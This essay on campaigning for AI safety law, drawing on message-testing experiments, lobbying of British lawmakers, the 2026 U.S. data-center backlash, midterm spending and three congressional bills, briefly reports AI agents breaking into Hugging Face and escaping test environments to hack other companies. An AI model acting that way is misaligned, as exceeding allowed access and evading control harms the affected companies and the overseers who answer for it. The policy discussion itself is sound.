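About a quarter of the control group participants who said they would sign a petition chose the optimistic one, but it received only 12 percent of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52 percent and the pessimistic one 36 percent.

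About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy views. Half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but most of them meant talking to family, friends and colleagues, which is not mobilization.

The study provides little evidence about AI catastrophic risk, because its messages were about work. It also took place almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A warning about mass death might have a different effect, especially after that attack.

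More intensive persuasion can get people to sign petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, researchers used conversations with AI models to try to persuade participants to sign real petitions, give money to charity or change their opinions. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behavior. A campaign therefore cannot assume that the argument that changes the most minds will also get the most signatures.

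### Showing workers what AI can do

Seeing AI do a task may affect people differently from hearing a politician describe it. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 manuscript, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of an AI system doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

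For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. Using generative AI did not make people feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and it made them more positive about the technology. They nevertheless became more supportive of progressive social policy.

The results may differ because the experiments gave people different roles. A translator might see software as a replacement after watching it translate a contract, but as a tool after using it to finish work early. If roles explain the difference, the spread of chatbots will not necessarily make people more willing to restrict them. Both experiments measured policy preferences, so neither shows that a worker who felt threatened would join a campaign.

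### Ranking the warnings

Campaigners also want to know which harm to talk about. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

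Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The weapons messages did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Because AI catastrophic risk includes the misuse of AI to build such weapons, the public may find that form of it considerably more compelling than existential risk.

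The test measured which messages people preferred, and nobody had to sign or write anything. Participants chose the most and least compelling message in each set, so the test only compared messages with each other, and some theme had to come last even if all six would have led many people to protest. With only three messages per theme, a single weak one could also change the ranking. Mental health averaged well below zero largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, and without it the average would have been about zero.

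The result for jobs needs particular caution because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, as workers replaced by robots were expected to do.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, for the campaign agency Blue State and for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want to mobilize people, and the ranking supports the strategy they recommend. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

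They suggest three psychological reasons why it did: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI.

The nuclear freeze movement counts against the first reason, that people avoid thinking about death, because it drew huge crowds to protest a danger that strongly reminded them of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That reply supports their point about personal experience but weakens their point about avoiding death, because those memories must have made death easier to imagine.

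A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. The director of the research group Social Change Lab wrote in a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no research existed on mobilizing people around AI governance. In March 2026 the lab reported a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about AI's harms and then said how willing they were to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest.

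Extinction therefore came last in two countries, with different methods. The results for jobs are less consistent, partly because the American test had no environmental messages. The British ranking also shows that the harm most likely to move people need not be the largest, since few people who fear an AI catastrophe would consider AI's use of water and electricity a greater harm.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3 percent in the Change.org experiment. The petitions were different, and signing was probably easier in one survey than in the other. The British figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which harm led people to sign.

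The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This could help explain extinction's low score, because it is hard to be angry about a harm that has not happened. But in the Change.org experiment, the balanced petition received the most signatures of the three, even though participants in the follow-up survey associated it least with anger and fear. Anger may help get people to act without making them favor the angriest demand, especially when their names will be public.

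### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Some researchers who study discrimination or misinformation have objected that extinction warnings might distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

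The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In a comment quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes added that people consistently prioritized current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

This is good evidence against the distraction objection as it applies to public worry. But legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one danger could still displace another there even if voters worry about both.

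The experiments also measured concern, not action. They remove one reason to avoid talking about extinction, but they do not show that talking about it mobilizes anyone. Their result is compatible with the rankings, because people can become more worried about extinction after a warning and still be more willing to act on something else.

### The case for and against leading with extinction

Many critics of leading with extinction want campaigners to start with harms people already recognize, win their support and then explain the larger risks. These critics do not necessarily think the danger of extinction is small. They cite surveys and examples of public action. In February 2026, PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, in London. A petition against a data center in one Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures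 and stopped the project.

The comparison is not quite fair, because marching through a city takes far more effort than signing a petition. The residents also had a specific building to oppose and a local authority that could block it, which may explain their success as much as the warning does.

The critics also need a reason to think that acting on nearer harms would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws prompted by the suicides of teenagers who used chatbots could require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks. Some critics cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed years of campaigning over children such as Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. Britain later extended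 the law to AI chatbots.

That example shows that a law about one harm can expand to cover a closely related one. But testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not reveal whether an AI agent might escape from the computers where its developer is testing it. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could lead to age limits for chatbots and go no further, and that companies could present the whole subject as a moral panic.

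ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI, tells people directly about that risk. It wants to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know about the risk and know that others know. Suppose a hundred people in a town privately fear extinction from AI, but each believes that the neighbors would find the idea ridiculous, so none of them calls a meeting. They would not learn from a local campaign about jobs that they share this fear, but they might from an open discussion of extinction.

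Being direct about the risk of extinction also makes a campaign's demand clearer. People who join because they fear extinction are more likely to want limits on what AI companies build. Those who join over their electricity bills have no particular reason to support such limits, and they may leave when the utility lowers their bills.

The rankings cannot settle this disagreement because they measure how the average person responds, while a movement depends heavily on a few unusually committed people. Suppose, out of 10,000 people, a message about jobs persuades 500 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction persuades 50 to sign and five to spend every weekend organizing. The jobs message would rank higher in a survey, but the extinction message may do more for the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves an example of people mobilized by such a message, since they write,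 "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

They think such people are unusual, which is probably true, and it limits how large a movement built on the risk of extinction could become. Their rarity does not show that the movement should recruit them in some other way. A better test would randomly assign towns to one kind of campaign or the other, then count how many people were still volunteering a year later and record what they were asking for.

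### Persuading legislators

ControlAI's best evidence that warnings lead people to act comes from politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a campaign that began in September 2024, in which ControlAI's staff explained the risk of extinction to British parliamentarians in person, then asked them to support a public statement. Of the first 140 briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 only with their staff. In its report on 2025, ControlAI said it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition. It also said its work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

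Only about three people worked on the British campaign, and they began without contacts in Parliament. So a warning that ranks last in surveys of the public can still persuade many politicians. Supporting a statement is also an observable act, unlike telling a pollster that a message is compelling.

But a legislator at a briefing, unlike most people reached by a public campaign, can ask questions and is paid to consider national dangers. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, an earlier account by ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez, explains that members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Most of the staff García Martínez met knew little or nothing about AI, and politicians valued the chance to ask basic questions. Because politicians and their staff lack expertise, a small group can reach them more easily.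 AI companies presumably can too, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

The campaign had no comparison group, so it cannot show that warning of extinction persuaded lawmakers better than another warning would have. Three persistent people with a well-prepared briefing on children's safety might have won more support. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually interested in AI, and signing a statement required little of them.

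In March 2026 a group of MPs went further and proposed an amendment that would have the government report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes the amendment as the first piece of proposed British legislation to recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. Its 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and two of them had signed ControlAI's statement.

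ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members instead of the government very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. The bill would have a better chance if ministers adopted it, but they have less reason to when few voters are asking for it.

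## The backlash against AI and its effect on safety law

Americans mobilized against AI in 2026, though mostly against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and opponents won 40 of them. A month later, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. If anger over data centers helped produce those proposals, it could lead to stronger laws on AI catastrophic risk, even though few people vote, march or give money because of that risk.

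### Why people can stop a data center

New York imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers in July 2026, and some of the local votes in November went further. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies seeking tax breaks, according to Semafor reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Ohio had almost 20 of the 41 local measures. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls Harwood, North Dakota, the industry's only win.

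A company that wants to build a data center needs land, a permit, a lot of electricity and often a tax break. Residents can therefore find out who owns the project, when the council will vote on it and which officials could refuse. Each resident also has far more influence than in a national campaign. Suppose a resident expects the project to add $20 a month to their electricity bill for ten years, or $2,400, and values a free evening at $50. Spending that evening at a council meeting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of stopping the project by about 2 percentage points. A good speaker may have that much influence over a council of five, but hardly anyone has it over Congress.

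Voters also lose little by rejecting a data center. Their town may miss out on tax revenue and construction jobs, but they can keep using AI, since a chatbot works just as well when its computers are in another state. This may be why opponents won nearly every vote even though half of American adults use chatbots.

The 41 places were probably not typical, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already unhappy. Even so, Goldman Sachs warned the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data center capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer.

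### Jobs and children's chatbots

Workers who fear AI can't vote against a particular building, so they have mostly had to act through unions. The best-known case is the 2023 Hollywood strike, when about 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. Their new contract limited how studios could use AI, though they were also striking over pay and staffing. In the 2026 midterms, two unions for teachers and professors helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigned against candidates friendly to the AI industry.

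Politicians have begun to offer these workers a remedy. In August, Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed a tax program to protect them, something no major party had offered workers displaced by robots. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that progressive Democrats have united around worker protections and moratoria.

Campaigns over children's use of chatbots have needed even fewer people. In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee. The next month, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim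 and Irwin, 2026). Like Lois Gibbs at Love Canal, the parents could describe a severe injury to a particular child and name the company they blamed. The remedy also burdened adults so little that few would object to it.

### Extinction groups have few marchers but rich donors

PauseAI's London protest drew about 300 people, far fewer than the nuclear freeze march of 1982. In September 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. More people will act when it takes only a minute. More than 100,000 signed an online statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published in October 2025.

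Lists of supporters are a poor measure of commitment. The industry-backed group Build American AI advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer found that it had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar per name. Groups campaigning on AI extinction risk could presumably buy a similar list.

Their main strength is money. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, those focused on AI spent $72.3 million in the 2026 cycle, with $44.4 million coming from groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's groups. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the main network concerned with catastrophic risk. Other pro-regulation spenders include groups like Guardrails Alliance, which worry more about who controls AI than about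 extinction.

Olson's theory allows for this, since one donor with enough money and concern can pay for a campaign alone. AI safety groups have overcome the free-rider problem this way, but as a result they rely on money from a company that their proposed laws would regulate.

### What AI did in the midterms

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on November 3, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Hashim judged that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, which fits the polls in which about 1 percent of voters ranked it first. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about technology.

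Candidates thought the subject was worth spending money on. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. It especially wanted to attack Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. A super PAC allied with President Trump attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers.

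Extinction also came up, but less often. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligent AI. He won, but other Democrats won unexpectedly that night without proposing anything similar.

The campaign groups' results look like a triumph for regulation.

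| Group | What it wanted | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Less political power for the AI industry | Every candidate they opposed lost |

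Gage counts 11 defeats for the candidates in the last row, but that total includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people who lost were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Public First is a better test because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. If its money or message had moved many votes, its Republicans should have done better than they did. In one Florida district, Public First's safety network backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and the industry's Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than what campaign groups thought of the candidate's views on AI. But the national swing does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

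Politicians may still conclude that siding with the industry is dangerous. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent at least $3.2 million to help Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Members of Congress are unlikely to work out how much of Graham's defeat was due to the national swing. Hashim expects them to fear the industry's money less than before.

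### Three proposals in Congress

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
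|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Meeting government safety standards before release |

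The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the fears of people who worry about losing control of AI. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

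The sponsors mostly explain their proposals by pointing to accidents and expert warnings. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Beyer cites recent incidents and the "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Schiff wrote in September about developers losing control of AI agents that work together, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). None of these statements mentions data centers or electricity bills.

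The timing also suggests that the incidents came first. In June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that by mid-September, seven weeks before the midterms, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Congressional interest was therefore rising before anyone knew the results of the data center votes.

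Voters did affect how some members argued for new rules. After the election, Trahan wrote that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters wanted. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wanted to win that year. Moran had already sponsored a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI to be able to shut it down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). So voters' worries may have given him a better argument for a position he already held.

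### Who has joined the campaign for safety law

Some groups that usually work on other harms have endorsed laws against catastrophic risk. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), 20 organizations told the Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, as well as groups founded to prevent an AI catastrophe.

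This is good evidence that concern about present harms can support safety law, at least among professional advocates. These groups had other priorities, and the letter deferred extra rules for children's chatbots. But the signers did not include the people who had filled council meetings and won votes. No union signed, and neither did any group formed to oppose a data center.

Other critics of the industry reject the emphasis on advanced AI altogether. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the industry's power, argued that artificial general intelligence had become "the argument to end all other arguments", and asked who benefits from so much attention to it. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* recommends connecting AI with economic populism and opposition to the power of technology companies. Someone who thinks warnings about superintelligence are advertising will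 gladly vote against a data center, but may see a law on superintelligence as a distraction.

A coalition like this is better at stopping things than at agreeing on a law. In 2025 it helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the proposal's chief supporter, but backed out in less than a day. Musicians worried about copyright, child-safety groups, state officials and people afraid of extinction could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what the states should do.

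### What a fight over a building can lead to

The hopeful view is that local opposition builds general pressure on the industry. Residents who beat a large company learn how to organize and have less reason to think nobody can control AI. Legislators learn that they can oppose AI companies and keep their seats. Irwin and colleagues think Congress could now seriously consider liability for developers, bans on new data centers and even bans on superintelligence. One precedent is Love Canal, where a dispute over a few hundred houses led to a national law on toxic waste.

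Local opposition could also slow AI development directly. Companies need data centers to train more capable models, so if moratoria delayed 45 percent of the planned expansion, safety researchers and regulators might have more time. Voters would then have reduced the risk even though they only wanted lower bills.

Companies may instead give residents what they want and carry on. Suppose a $1 billion data center would add $20 a month to the bills of 10,000 households. Covering the whole increase would cost the company $2.4 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of the data center's price. In 2026 the Trump administration reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centers, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Moderate Democrats often prefer community benefit agreements,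 in which a developer offers a town money or services, to outright bans. Either remedy could end a local campaign without making the AI any safer.

Companies can also build elsewhere. The Information reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is looking at converting old telephone buildings. A developer that loses a vote in Ohio may find a willing county in another state, or a government abroad that would accept the project and where American inspectors would have less access.

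The winegrowers at Wyhl and the people who feared a meltdown could both get what they wanted by stopping the same nuclear plant. Data centers are different, because one built in another county doesn't raise residents' bills, but the AI that runs there could threaten them just as much as if it were next door.

So far there is more evidence that the backlash has weakened the industry politically than that it has made people care about catastrophe. The proposals in Congress address loss of control because of a series of incidents and a small group of advocates, while the election strengthened the party more likely to pass them. To test whether the backlash also builds concern about AI safety, researchers could track how many people who signed petitions against data centers later contact Congress about it. They could also check whether members whose constituents voted on data centers are more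 likely than similar members to sponsor safety bills.

### Safety laws that passed without a movement

The first important American laws on catastrophic AI risk needed little public pressure to pass, and neither followed large marches. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar aims. Each law had a determined sponsor (Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York) and the support of a few advocacy groups, so both men fit Wilson's description of political entrepreneurs.

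Both states had considered stronger measures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Headlines on Transformer's policy page in December 2025 described Hochul as gutting the RAISE Act and trying to make it resemble SB 53. So states could pass disclosure rules with little public attention, but had more trouble passing rules that might block a product's release or make a company pay for the damage.

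Companies were well represented politically during this period. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Leading the Future launched that August with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

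The donors achieved less than they hoped. Leading the Future and its affiliates spent $8.2 million opposing Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress, more than a quarter of all they had spent by mid-October. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The campaign against Bores may still have frightened other state legislators considering a similar law, but election results cannot show this.

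Public attention can affect a company even when it comes from relatively few people. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Safety advocates were furious, and within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A few hundred well-informed critics may have been enough, because Anthropic's reputation depends on them. A company that cares less about its standing with safety researchers would have had less reason to respond.

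A strong federal law faces higher hurdles than a state one. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had passed House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

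Hashim expects a strong bill to pass Congress early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. That forecast assumes Democrats can agree, but one party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." Public pressure would probably help most in winning over the Republicans whose votes the bill still needs, because a quiet briefing gives them little protection if they defy the president. Republican voters who oppose data centers might provide that protection, but only if they also want limits on AI itself.

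### Leicht's case for keeping safety out of the spotlight

Some people who want AI regulation would rather the public paid less attention to the issue. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy on it depends less on the merits. Because AI's effects are hard to trace, he expects voters to blame it for unemployment that has other causes, and politicians to use it to support whatever they already believe. His example is Bernie Sanders, whose support for pausing AI fits a long career of opposing corporate power. The success of the proposal will then depend on what voters think of democratic socialism, prices and the state of the country.

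Leicht thinks this matters most for policies that do harm if they are slightly wrong. For example, a law might require government approval before a company sells a powerful model to the public, but not cover models the company uses internally. The company might respond by keeping its best model to itself and using it to speed up its own research. The law would look tough, but the most dangerous use would continue where outsiders could not see it. An angry public could easily demand such a law without noticing the gap.

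Leicht wants companies and safety advocates to compromise on rules for the most advanced AI while few people are watching. Other measures, such as large payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI, could never pass without public demand, so Leicht wants experts to have good proposals ready before that demand arrives. Leicht admits to being troubled by delaying the public's say, but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

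One reply is that companies have little reason to compromise when the public isn't paying attention. They have more lobbyists than their critics and can live with no law at all, so they benefit from delay. Culpepper studied banks and found that business has the same advantage on technical issues that voters ignore. Early AI legislation supports this reply, since the states that acted quietly ended up with disclosure rules, and the bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws. The proposals in Congress became stronger after the summer's incidents made AI risk front-page news.

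They did not become as crude as Leicht's argument implies. The SAFE AI Act is a detailed plan that covers models companies use internally as well as those they release. One reason may be that catastrophic risk is still a minor issue for voters, so specialists could write the text while general anger at AI companies made legislators willing to listen. If so, Leicht's warning has not really been tested, and won't be unless millions of voters begin to demand a particular rule.

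The FRONTIER Act's history offers some support for Leicht's argument. Two Republicans, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, promoted the original version in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Trahan had a version that left state laws in place, but Obernolte had not formally joined it. A stronger bill with fewer Republican supporters may be less useful than a weaker one that can become law.

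Leicht's argument also depends on the public more than it first appears to. Leicht tells companies to compromise now because, if they block every reasonable rule, their opponents will turn to populists who will impose worse ones. That threat works only if companies believe voters could be roused against them. They might have doubted this before November 2026, but they have since lost 40 of 41 votes on their buildings.
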